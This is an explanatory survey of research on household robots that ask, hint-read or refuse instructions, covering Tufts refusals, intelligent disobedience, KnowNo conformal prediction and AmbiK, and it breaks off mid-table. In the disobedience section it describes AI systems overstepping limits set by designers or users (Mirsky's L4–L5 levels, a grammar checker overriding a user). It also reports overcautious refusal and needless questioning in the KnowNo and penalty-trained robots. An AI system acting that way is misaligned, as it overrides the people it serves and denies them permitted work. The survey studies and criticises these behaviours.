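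The trial period seems worth having, but how a robot handles ten instructions about letters is weak evidence of how it will handle medicines. An owner would do better to grant latitude for one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Asking about the gap

The robot in the obedience model can obey or disobey, but it can't ask. On Friday, a confirmation request ("You usually keep these. Shall I bin this one?") would add only about 0.15 points by the robot's own estimate, even if the owner's answer were certain to be right. But if there is a 10% chance that the robot's model is wrong and the owner's "bin" is correct, asking is worth about 1.1 points, which may well justify the interruption. The robot therefore has good reason to ask when an instruction conflicts with its estimate, especially while its model is new.

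The robot can also ask about the preference itself. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the fact that people's demonstrations are more consistent in the respects they are paying attention to. If someone always holds a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care how close it gets to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot says it is unsure how to treat that distance and asks for more demonstrations with it in mind.

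Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved its learned preferences by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available movements. New demonstrations made the preferences worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own attempt. These effects are small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same signal to choose which preferences to ask people about. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about anything that isn't on the list.

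### Reading an act as a deliberate hint

An owner who knows that the robot is learning may choose an instruction or action partly to make their wishes clear. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) takes this into account when it interprets what its owner does.

In their example, a person and a robot are building with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The person goes first and wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A will place a block at the side. Someone who wants B can start at the side or on top, so a robot that reads the act literally expects them to start at the side half the time.

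Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the person wanting A. After the person places a block at the side, the probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still favours B and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side. The result is B either way, so a person who wants A cannot get it. The same happens whenever the starting probability of A is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

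Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons one round further. A person who wants B and anticipates the literal robot's response will start on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt. Starting at the side would slightly raise the risk that the robot misplaces its block. So if the person starts at the side, they must want A. The robot reaches this conclusion from any starting probability and completes A. The person gives up nothing by giving this hint, since the side was a correct place for the block anyway.

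They prove that a single round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint plan when each goal has actions that distinguish it from the others and using those actions carries no penalty. Finding the best plan for such games normally requires planning over every belief the robot might form, which is too slow for a working robot. With this method, the computation grows only with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. They call the resulting robot corrigible because the owner can steer it to any goal, which is a narrower property than accepting shutdown.

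The proof requires a person who is almost perfectly rational. The advantage of giving the clearer hint can be tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes less likely to make mistakes. The block-building results are also calculations, with no human participants.

Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that wrongly reading hints into an owner's acts is never better than missing real ones, and may be worse. They then used routes that 60 people had taken across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their route. A method that took the routes literally inferred the safe colours more accurately than one that looked for hints, even from the people who were trying to teach, although in that group the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 30% of that group behaved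 more like people who weren't teaching.

The block example shows what is at stake. If the person wants A 20% of the time, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person gives deliberate hints |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads acts literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot reads acts as hints | 60% | 100% |

With a person who isn't thinking about the robot, the literal robot is right more often, but only because it always builds B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of criticism by arguing that a robot that responds more strongly to hints gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That control is useful only to an owner who knows how the robot will interpret a block at the side, so such a robot should explain its convention before relying on it.

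## The Tufts robot that objected to walking off a table

A robot that follows the obedience model can ignore an instruction without explaining why. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot at Tufts University that gives its reason aloud and lets the person answer.

The robot, a 23-inch-tall humanoid called a Nao, stood on a desk. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. Then, as it faced the edge, the person said, "Walk forward." The robot answered that it could not, because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the instruction, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. "I will catch you," said the person. The robot said, "Okay." When the person told it to walk forward again, it stepped off the desk and the person caught it.

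### Five conditions

Briggs and Scheutz separate understanding an instruction from accepting it. A robot may know exactly what "Could you deliver the package?" means and still have grounds to decline. They list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction to do X. The kitchen examples are added here:

| Condition | The robot's question | How it could fail in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
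| Knowledge | Do I know how to do X? | It has no skill for tying a rubbish bag |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do X? | The bag is too heavy |
| Goal priority and timing | Can I do X right now? | It is carrying a hot pan |
| Social role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do X? | The speaker is a passing stranger |
| Permissibility | Does X violate any principle? | A child is standing in the way |

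The demonstration software handles these conditions in a simple form, and in a slightly different order:

1. It works out whether the sentence means that the person wants the robot to do something.
2. It looks for a stored script for that action. If there is none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
3. It reasons about role and permissibility. If either condition fails, it finds the belief responsible and builds a reply from it.
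4. It starts the action and watches for failure. If the script reports a cause, the robot names it. Otherwise it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

The third step rests on one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result the person wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave it undone. In the demonstration, it gets that permission only when the action might harm someone, including the robot itself.

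This explains why the robot replied differently to the same instruction. When it was first told "Walk forward", it had no belief about the edge, so the instruction passed the third step. The walking script then switched on the sonar, found no floor and failed, and the software recorded the cause. When the robot was told "Walk forward" again, it already believed there was no floor ahead. A rule links moving a metre forward without support to possible harm, so the instruction failed at the third step and the robot did not try to walk.

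That rule applies only if the robot knows of no exception, and the promise "I will catch you" was an exception. The robot still believed that there was no floor ahead, but it no longer inferred that walking would hurt it.

The spoken reason made this possible. Ackerman points out in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that a person who knows why the robot refused can supply the information it lacks. In a companion video, the robot declines to walk into a wall that the person knows isn't solid. A bare "no" would leave the person guessing whether to rephrase, explain or give up. The Tufts robot needed only one sentence, whereas the letter-sorting robot in the obedience model needed four contrary instructions to get back to even odds.

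### Hand-written rules and a trusting robot

Someone had to write the robot's rules about edges and obstacles. Briggs and Scheutz also wrote by hand the function that turns a failed check into an explanation, and they call their videos a proof of concept. A home contains far more hazards than anyone will list, and such rules would not link a heap of papers to a lost passport unless an engineer had thought of that risk.

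A language-model planner already has much of that general knowledge, but its explanations are less dependable. The Tufts robot's reply comes from the same belief that blocks the action, whereas a planner that writes "this looks unsafe" may have reached its refusal in some other way. For this reason, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in their 2021 review, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, that robots need explicit principles they can cite in their own defence.

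The robot also trusted the promise without checking whether the person's hands were anywhere near the desk. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

Honest people can also mislead the robot. Their article imagines a distracted owner who tells a robot to pour olive oil on the salad, not realising that it is still beside a hot stove. If the robot objected only that pouring was unsafe, the owner might sincerely reply that it was fine, so it would be better for the robot to say where it is standing. If the hazard is serious, the robot should also check for itself before accepting an assurance. Before walking off a table, for example, it could check that someone's arms are within reach.

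### Whose instructions count

Under the role condition, a supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, and an administrator can also set goals from a reserved list. In a home, a child might be allowed to ask the robot for a glass of juice but not to tell it to switch off the smoke alarm. A third Tufts video shows the robot refusing someone who lacks the required authority.

Briggs and colleagues give examples of failures without this check. A robot follows a stranger who says "Please follow me." A care-home robot leaves the common area, where it should be on duty, because one resident wants help in a bedroom. A contractor asks for one more plank, and the robot tears it off the neighbour's fence. The contractor's right to ask for a plank didn't entitle the robot to take the neighbour's property.

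The published rules cover who can oblige the robot to act, but not who can get it to drop a safety objection. These permissions should be separate, so that a guest who may ask for a drink cannot also persuade the robot to drop an objection about the stove.

### How people react to a refusal

In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in the Scientific American article, participants had to tell a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower and said it was proud of it. When a participant told it to knock that tower down, the robot protested that it had only just built the tower. The second time, it said it had worked hard on the tower, and the third time it knelt and made a sobbing noise. If told a fourth time, it obeyed. Of the 23 people who faced these protests, 12 left the red tower standing. In a comparison group whose robot never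 objected, everyone had the tower knocked down.

Briggs and colleagues report that between a third and a half of participants gave up in this way in several versions of the experiment. The effect appeared with humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and with speech and text. But a hidden operator controlled the robots, and the protests contained no information about danger. The experiments therefore show that people yield to a robot's pleading, not that they weigh its reasons. The Scientific American article warns that a company could exploit people's attachment to robots to sell things to owners.

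The wording of a robot's objection also matters. In an experiment described in the review, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two players the game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke ("It's wrong!"). Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and this was the only pairing that clearly made them like the robot less. They found the mild question somewhat too soft for the wallet request. A robot that is unsure how bad a request is should therefore lean towards a mild response.

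However, no single wording of a refusal will suit everyone. In a follow-up with 118 people, men liked a male-presenting robot more after a strong refusal but liked a female-presenting robot less.

Briggs and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a robot can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders if it asks for clarification of an unacceptable request instead of rejecting it. For example, a robot that asks "Which pocket of the wallet?" implies that it is willing to look.

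Offering an alternative seems to help when a robot refuses an instruction. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 54 people rate robots' responses to risky instructions, such as a supervisor's request to lift an overloaded crate. They trusted refusals most when the robot proposed something safer, such as fetching a dolly, and rated expressions of worry as more empathic. Similarly, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which people found chatbots' brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

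Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse. Blocking the option to comply when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance. Training with a penalty for safety violations made the robots overcautious, and refusing a sound instruction has drawbacks too.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

The Tufts robot objected mainly to protect itself. The case for refusal is stronger when a command endangers the owner, and the usual model for this is the guide dog. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) propose building a robot that can do a guide dog's work, including what trainers call intelligent disobedience, in which the dog refuses an unsafe command or even insists on a different course.

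In their scheme, the robot goes through five stages. At a road crossing, it would start from a standing objective of keeping the handler safe, then identify the handler's immediate objective of reaching the other side. Next, it would infer that the handler plans to walk straight across now. It would then check the plan for consistency and find that an approaching car makes it unsafe. In the last stage, mediation, the robot could propose waiting, ask a question or refuse to move.

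A robot that infers a plan can help in ways that a robot with only a list of forbidden actions cannot. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, give the example of an intelligent cane that directs its user around a blocked route, although nobody is in danger. The argument for overriding the user is weaker there, because the cane could mention the blockage instead and the user might have a reason to go that way anyway.

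Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sorts such behaviour by how much autonomy a system has:

| Level | Autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor (only apparent disobedience) |
| L1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user dismissed the correction |
| L2 | Handles well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum refuses to continue with a small animal in its path |
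| L3 | Full autonomy in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| L4 | Full autonomy within constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a forbidden zone in an emergency |
| L5 | Full autonomy | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission |

A guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at L3. Examples higher up the scale are harder to defend. At L4 and L5, the system breaks limits set by its designers, which is hard to reconcile with Mirsky's own safeguard that designers should keep ultimate control. Even the grammar checker at L1 overrides someone who has already considered and rejected the correction. Mirsky recommends starting with settings such as guiding, where the robot and person share all their objectives, and clearly limiting what the robot may do alone.

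Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) object to calling all of this disobedience. They argue in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* that a machine that merely fails to conform has not disobeyed, because disobeying requires some understanding of the instruction. Mirsky answers a different objection, that programmers put the behaviour there, by pointing out that the robot disobeys its user and not its developers, but this doesn't address the point about understanding. The distinction matters in practice because a wheelchair whose sensor cuts the motor near a kerb may prevent an accident, but it can't tell its user which part of the instruction was the problem or what would resolve it.

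### Who has the last word

The guide dog's refusal is right because the dog can see the car and the handler can't. A robot with a dirty camera may wrongly detect a car and leave its owner stranded at the kerb. Machines are sometimes wrong, so Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a refusal must come with reasons and that people must be able to override some refusals.

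This goes further than the Tufts demonstration. "I will catch you" removed the grounds for the objection, but the person had no way to say "I know, do it anyway", and repeating the instruction had no effect. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user force compliance on some grounds, provided that the user has the authority and accepts liability:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
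|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The second and third rows follow the principle that people can accept a risk for themselves but not for a bystander. The guide robot is a problem for this scheme because Slavkovik and colleagues elsewhere put it among the cases where the user should have no override, since complying could cause serious direct harm. One way to reconcile the two is to let the override depend on whether the user knows the danger. A surgeon who insists on a risky procedure understands what could happen, while a blind pedestrian who says "go" may not know about the car. The robot should therefore describe the danger before it accepts an override.

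The fifth row is too permissive. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. A user willing to accept liability could apparently persuade it to send them, even though the victims would not have agreed to anything. Scheutz, by contrast, wrote in 2016 that robots should never perform illegal actions. That would rule out an illegal U-turn to get a passenger to hospital faster, which Slavkovik and colleagues let the passenger force the robot to make.

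### When several principles apply at once

The 2015 robot had one principle, about harm, for deciding whether an action was permissible. In a home, several principles may apply and favour different actions. *ROBOTVALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how models used in robotics choose in such cases. In one scenario, an older woman is struggling on her way to the bathroom while her husband is out in the yard. The robot could offer help, stay nearby and respect her privacy, or call the husband to reduce the risk of a fall.

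Han and colleagues built the scenarios by giving language models the details of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models wrote a household situation, possible robot actions and the imagined reactions of everyone affected. They used those reactions to identify the value each action put first. The researchers had a model sort the values into ten norms, including safety, privacy, efficiency and "command" (following the owner's commands). An image generator drew each scene from the robot's viewpoint. The first version, in June 2026, had 10,073 scenarios. After a manual check of the images, the September revision kept 8,707, with 59,612 actions.

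The researchers tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They included versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2, RoboBrain2.0, InternVL and RLDX-1. When the models chose for themselves in the June tests, safety was among the two most favoured norms for all ten. Privacy and security, meaning the protection of sensitive information, came last for every model. In the bathroom scenario, a model with these preferences would favour calling the husband, regardless of how the woman felt about it.

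Han and colleagues then told the models which norm to put first, much as an owner might say "Her privacy matters most here." When this conflicted with a model's default choice, the models picked a matching action only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time in the revised results. That is not much better than chance, since each scenario has about seven actions and a random pick would match about one time in seven, or more often where several actions serve the same norm.

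The models fail partly because they misjudge what an action is for, but they also often fail to act on a priority they can recognise. In the June tests, when a request conflicted with their default, they could name the norm behind a single action in 35% to 50% of cases but chose the right action in only 7% to 17%. More specific requests, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", worked somewhat better. The models followed these in 16% to 31% of conflicting cases, compared with 61% to 79% when the request agreed with their default.

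These results come from fairly small models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The reactions that determined the right answers also came from language models, not from actual residents saying what mattered to them. The researchers filtered out reckless actions, so the test measures choices between defensible options, not whether a robot would refuse a dangerous instruction.

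Further training may fix this weakness. After being trained on the scenarios, the smallest Qwen model followed requested norms more often in scenes that were new to it. Han and colleagues also gave it a picture from a camera on a real robot arm, showing a person asleep near a table that needed cleaning. When told to put privacy first, the model chose to leave the table alone. They describe both tests as preliminary.

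## KnowNo: a robot that asks when an instruction has several readings

The Tufts robot understood "Walk forward" and objected to doing it, but a household robot will often receive instructions that could mean several different actions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's method, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), lets a language-model planner act alone when only one action is plausible and makes it ask a clarifying question otherwise. The designer chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and a statistical procedure sets how much doubt triggers a question. Much of the later work on robots that ask questions builds on KnowNo or compares itself with it.

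### Turning an instruction into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives the language model a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. The model writes four possible next actions that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, labels the options A to E and prompts the model to pick the correct one. It then reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter.

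Scoring letters avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long description of an action scores lower than a short one even if the action is more likely. Two phrasings of the same action would also split its probability between them. In a test with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help every time when Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, and 79% of the time when they scored letters.

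KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These form the prediction set, the actions that the robot cannot rule out at the chosen confidence level. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks the person to choose, usually in ordinary language ("Do you like peanut butter or not?"). If the person finds that none of the options is right, they stop the robot.

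### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A guessed threshold may be unreliable because language models are often overconfident, so an option with a probability of 90% may be right much less often than that. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold by checking how the model did on a calibration set, a collection of cases where the right answer is known. Each case consists of a scene, an instruction and the action the person wanted.

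Every case gets a score:

κ = 1 - (probability the model gave to the right action)

A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely. Let N be the number of cases and 1 - ε the target success rate. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 - ε), rounded up.

Call that score q̂. An option enters the prediction set if its probability is at least 1 - q̂.

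Suppose the model gave the right actions in nine calibration cases probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.85. For a target of 70%, k is 10 × 0.7 = 7. The seventh score is 0.55, so the threshold is 0.45. For a target of 90%, k is 9, the ninth score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.15. Now the owner says, "Put the rice away."

| Option | Model's probability | 70% target | 90% target |
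|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tub in the fridge | 0.60 | kept | kept |
| Put the tub in the freezer | 0.20 | dropped | kept |
| Tip the rice into the bin | 0.11 | dropped | dropped |
| Put the tub in the cupboard | 0.07 | dropped | dropped |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | dropped | dropped |
| **Robot's response** | | puts it in the fridge | asks "Fridge or freezer?" |

A stricter target lowers the probability an option needs to stay in the set, so the robot asks more often.

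The set contains the right action at the chosen rate if the new situation comes from the same mix as the nine old ones. The new situation's right action also has a score, although the robot can't see it. Because all ten situations come from the same mix, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked. With the 70% target, the set misses the right action only if its score is one of the three largest, which happens 30% of the time. With the 90% target, the set misses it only if its score is the largest, which happens 10% of the time.

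This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives many right actions low probabilities during calibration, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still met its target of 85%, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

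The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, so an unlucky set could produce too high a threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and aim slightly above the target, to be 99% sure that the threshold from their particular set meets it. For a target of 85%, their formula gives a calibration level of about 89%.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the method also gives the smallest possible prediction sets on average. Smaller sets don't always mean fewer interruptions, since a question with two options disturbs the owner about as much as one with three.

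### Plans of several steps

Errors accumulate over a longer task. A robot that picks the right action 90% of the time at each of five independent steps will finish only 59% of its tasks. The steps of a real task aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next, and the ranking argument doesn't cover this case.

KnowNo deals with both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. Each calibration case is a full sequence of situations and right actions, scored by the lowest confidence the model gave the right action at any step. If the model gave the right actions 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the sequence counts as 0.35. The robot uses the resulting threshold at every step. If the lowest confidence in a sequence reaches the threshold, so do all the others, so the target applies to the whole task. The drawback is that basing the threshold on each sequence's lowest value makes it low,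 so the robot asks more questions.

Some instructions also have several acceptable actions, as when an owner asks for a soda and would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. For these, the software calibrates on the acceptable action the model rates highest.

### Trials in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues first simulated a robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. Some instructions used a loose name ("receptacle" for a bowl), some a vague number and some a vague position ("next to the green bowl"). They ran 200 trials of each kind with a target of 85%, and KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than any other method. It asked for help in 18% of cases with loose names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

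The main comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches the target, with no calibration. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Another method queried the model 20 times with different examples and counted its answers. It sometimes did well, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenes the model never gave the right option. Telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" also worked well at some success rates, but the designer could not choose the rate.

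On real robots, one task was to sort toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, when the instruction revealed only some of those tastes. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as "Put the Coke in the drawer", with two drawers in front of it. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to choose the right actions about as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare the amount of help:

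| Task and target | Method | Chose the right actions | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of tasks, 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of tasks, 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

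The questions clearly helped, but the robot asked a lot of them. Many of the instructions were vague on purpose, so the robot might ask fewer questions in an ordinary household. The kitchen robot also completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because its movements failed about one time in seven. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out successfully.

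### What the guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument holds only if the new situation is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen therefore has no guarantee in a family home. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases from its owner, but labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for longer tasks. A later change in the household could also make the cases out of date.

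The robot's own behaviour can cause such a change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee may fail when a system updates how it acts, because this can alter the data it later encounters. An owner who comes to trust the robot may start giving it vaguer instructions than those in the calibration set.

Even in familiar surroundings, the guarantee holds only on average across requests. If nine in ten requests were about crockery and the rest about medicines, a robot could meet an 85% target by getting 90% of the crockery requests right but only 40% of the medicine requests. It can also meet the target partly by luck. In one kitchen trial, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it". That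 happened to be what the person wanted, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

KnowNo also relies on the person to answer correctly. In the office kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of tasks, so if the person chose the wrong option one time in ten, the 87% would fall to about 80%. The scene description has to be right too. If it leaves out the second bowl, the robot won't ask which bowl to use.

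KnowNo's most serious gap is that it does not catch instructions that are clear but unwise. By its definition, throwing out the passport with the heap of papers is a success, because that is what the owner intended. The method also treats all errors alike, so fetching the wrong soda counts as much as starting a fire. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) similarly criticizes the guarantee for covering sets of options and not the consequences of the resulting actions.

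### Fewer needless questions

An overall success rate may not show how often a robot asks needless questions or guesses wrong. A robot might ask "Coke, Sprite or apple?" when the owner wanted a soda, and the attempt would still count as a success because the right drink was on the list. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) therefore measured how often a robot asked about a clear instruction and how often it was wrong when it acted without asking.

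Their method gives the language model a library of reasoning to consult. For each of 400 training tasks, people supply the valid actions and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks, and the model reads their explanations before reasoning about the new one. It can then either state its answer directly or pass its probabilities to conformal prediction. With GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%, the results on kitchen tasks that included safety hazards were:

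| | KnowNo | Introspective, with conformal prediction | Introspective, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action was among the options | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong when it acted without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Chose an unsafe action without asking | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

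KnowNo almost exactly met its target, but it asked questions about half of the clear instructions and got more than a third of its unassisted actions wrong. The questions made up for the mistakes because nearly every question leads to a success when the person answers correctly. The differences in the last row are one or two cases out of 200, so they are weak evidence about safety.

The version without a guarantee performed best. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since conformal prediction provides a guarantee but makes the robot more cautious. However, the guarantee would not hold in a different kitchen, so giving it up may matter less to an owner than it seems to.

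Some of their safety tests used clear but dangerous instructions, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". These tests go further than KnowNo, although Derner notes that refusing is at most one of the listed options.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer limit the number of questions as well as the number of errors. The software tries many combinations of the threshold and a second setting that makes the model's probabilities more even or more sharply peaked. It tests each combination on 400 calibration cases and keeps those that satisfy both limits with high statistical confidence. If none does, the designer learns before using the robot that the two limits are incompatible.

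Their robot also reasons about what the person wants before it compares actions. If it can't tell whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", it has no reason to ask, because a carrot goes into the same bin either way. KnowNo might list the two readings separately and ask the owner to choose between them, even though the answer would make no difference.

In a simulation where a robot vehicle had to guess which of five narrow hallways a person would drive through, Lidard and colleagues' method asked for help in 27% of trials and KnowNo in 58%, with nearly equal success. The reduction was smaller on real robots, from 98% to 87% of trials in one sorting task and from 93% to 85% in another. Improving the prediction model had a larger effect in the hallway simulation, where a better model reduced requests from 27% to 4% and the robot made none with the best model. Lidard and colleagues assume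 that the person's wishes come from a fixed list and that the person can put them into words, so the method would not help with a preference the owner has never thought about.

### AmbiK: a harder test in the kitchen

KnowNo's test scenes contained only about three or four objects. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions with the help of language models and checked them by hand. AmbiK's scenes average about 23 objects and its plans about seven steps. Each pair has a clear instruction and an ambiguous one, which often differ by a single word. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, "a ceramic mug" is clear and "a mug" is ambiguous.

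Ivanova and colleagues sort ambiguous instructions by the knowledge needed to resolve them. They think the robot should ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but not about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. The robot usually should not ask about safety either when general knowledge settles the matter, as when it has to pick a microwave-safe plate, although they consider an obvious question more acceptable in safety cases.

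KnowNo failed this test. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, it never asked for help. With two smaller Llama models, it asked about half the time, whether or not the instruction was clear. The researchers attribute the GPT models' failure to overconfidence, because these models gave one option nearly all the probability. When the researchers ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original tasks, it succeeded in 79% of cases and asked for help in 85%, roughly matching the published results. Its earlier success therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the simplicity of the scenes.

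The prediction sets also contained little of what the person wanted. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 80%, they included 28% of the expected keywords for clear instructions and 6% for those that depended on a preference. A robot that rarely lists the intended action is of little use to its owner, but these figures don't disprove the theorem, because matching keywords is different from choosing the correct option.

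The models in AmbiK date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable, but they may still fail to judge when to ask. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to only one person or to either of two. Depending on the prompt, o3 detected 73% or 84% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% or 36% of the clear ones correctly. The test involved text rather than a robot, but it shows the same tension between detecting ambiguity and acting when there is none.

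KnowNo needs the probabilities a model assigns to individual words or letters, but Derner points out that many current commercial models no longer provide them. A designer can instead ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. *PARAssist* (2026), in a review of earlier systems, describes another approach, in which the software shuffles the objects in the scene description and treats a change in the model's answer as a sign of ambiguity.

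### Asking a better question

KnowNo decides when to ask. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo does not address how to make the question easy to answer. Several systems from 2026 work on this problem, including *CIRRA* (2026), which checks whether each action in an instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and has a definite location. If not, the robot asks about the missing part and offers only choices it can carry out in that home.

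Whether an instruction is clear can depend on what is in the room. "Pick up the cup" is clear if there is one cup, ambiguous if there are three and impossible if there are none. *SG-CoT* (2026) lets the language model look up objects in a structured map of the scene before it decides whether to ask, which helps it identify what is unclear.

A list of five next actions doesn't suit a broad instruction such as "clean the room", because the owner has a whole arrangement in mind. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand such requests. Its system asks a series of questions about where things should go, then generates a picture of the finished room. The owner could spot a misplaced lamp in the picture before the robot moved anything, but a picture of a clear kitchen table would not show what the robot would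 put in the bin.

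## CATWAY: choosing between acting, asking and refusing by the cost of error

CATWAY, which Derner published in November 2026, takes into account how bad each error would be, whereas KnowNo treats all errors as equally bad. The robot estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then chooses whichever of acting, asking or refusing has the lowest expected loss.

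### The loss matrix

The robot should act on an instruction if it is clear, meaning that the robot can carry it out, the safety rules permit it and it has only one reasonable reading. The robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction, where different readings would lead it to do different things. It should refuse an instruction that is infeasible because it needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. It should also refuse an unsafe instruction, which is one that would break a safety rule or that the speaker has no authority to give.

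The loss matrix gives the cost of each response in each condition:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
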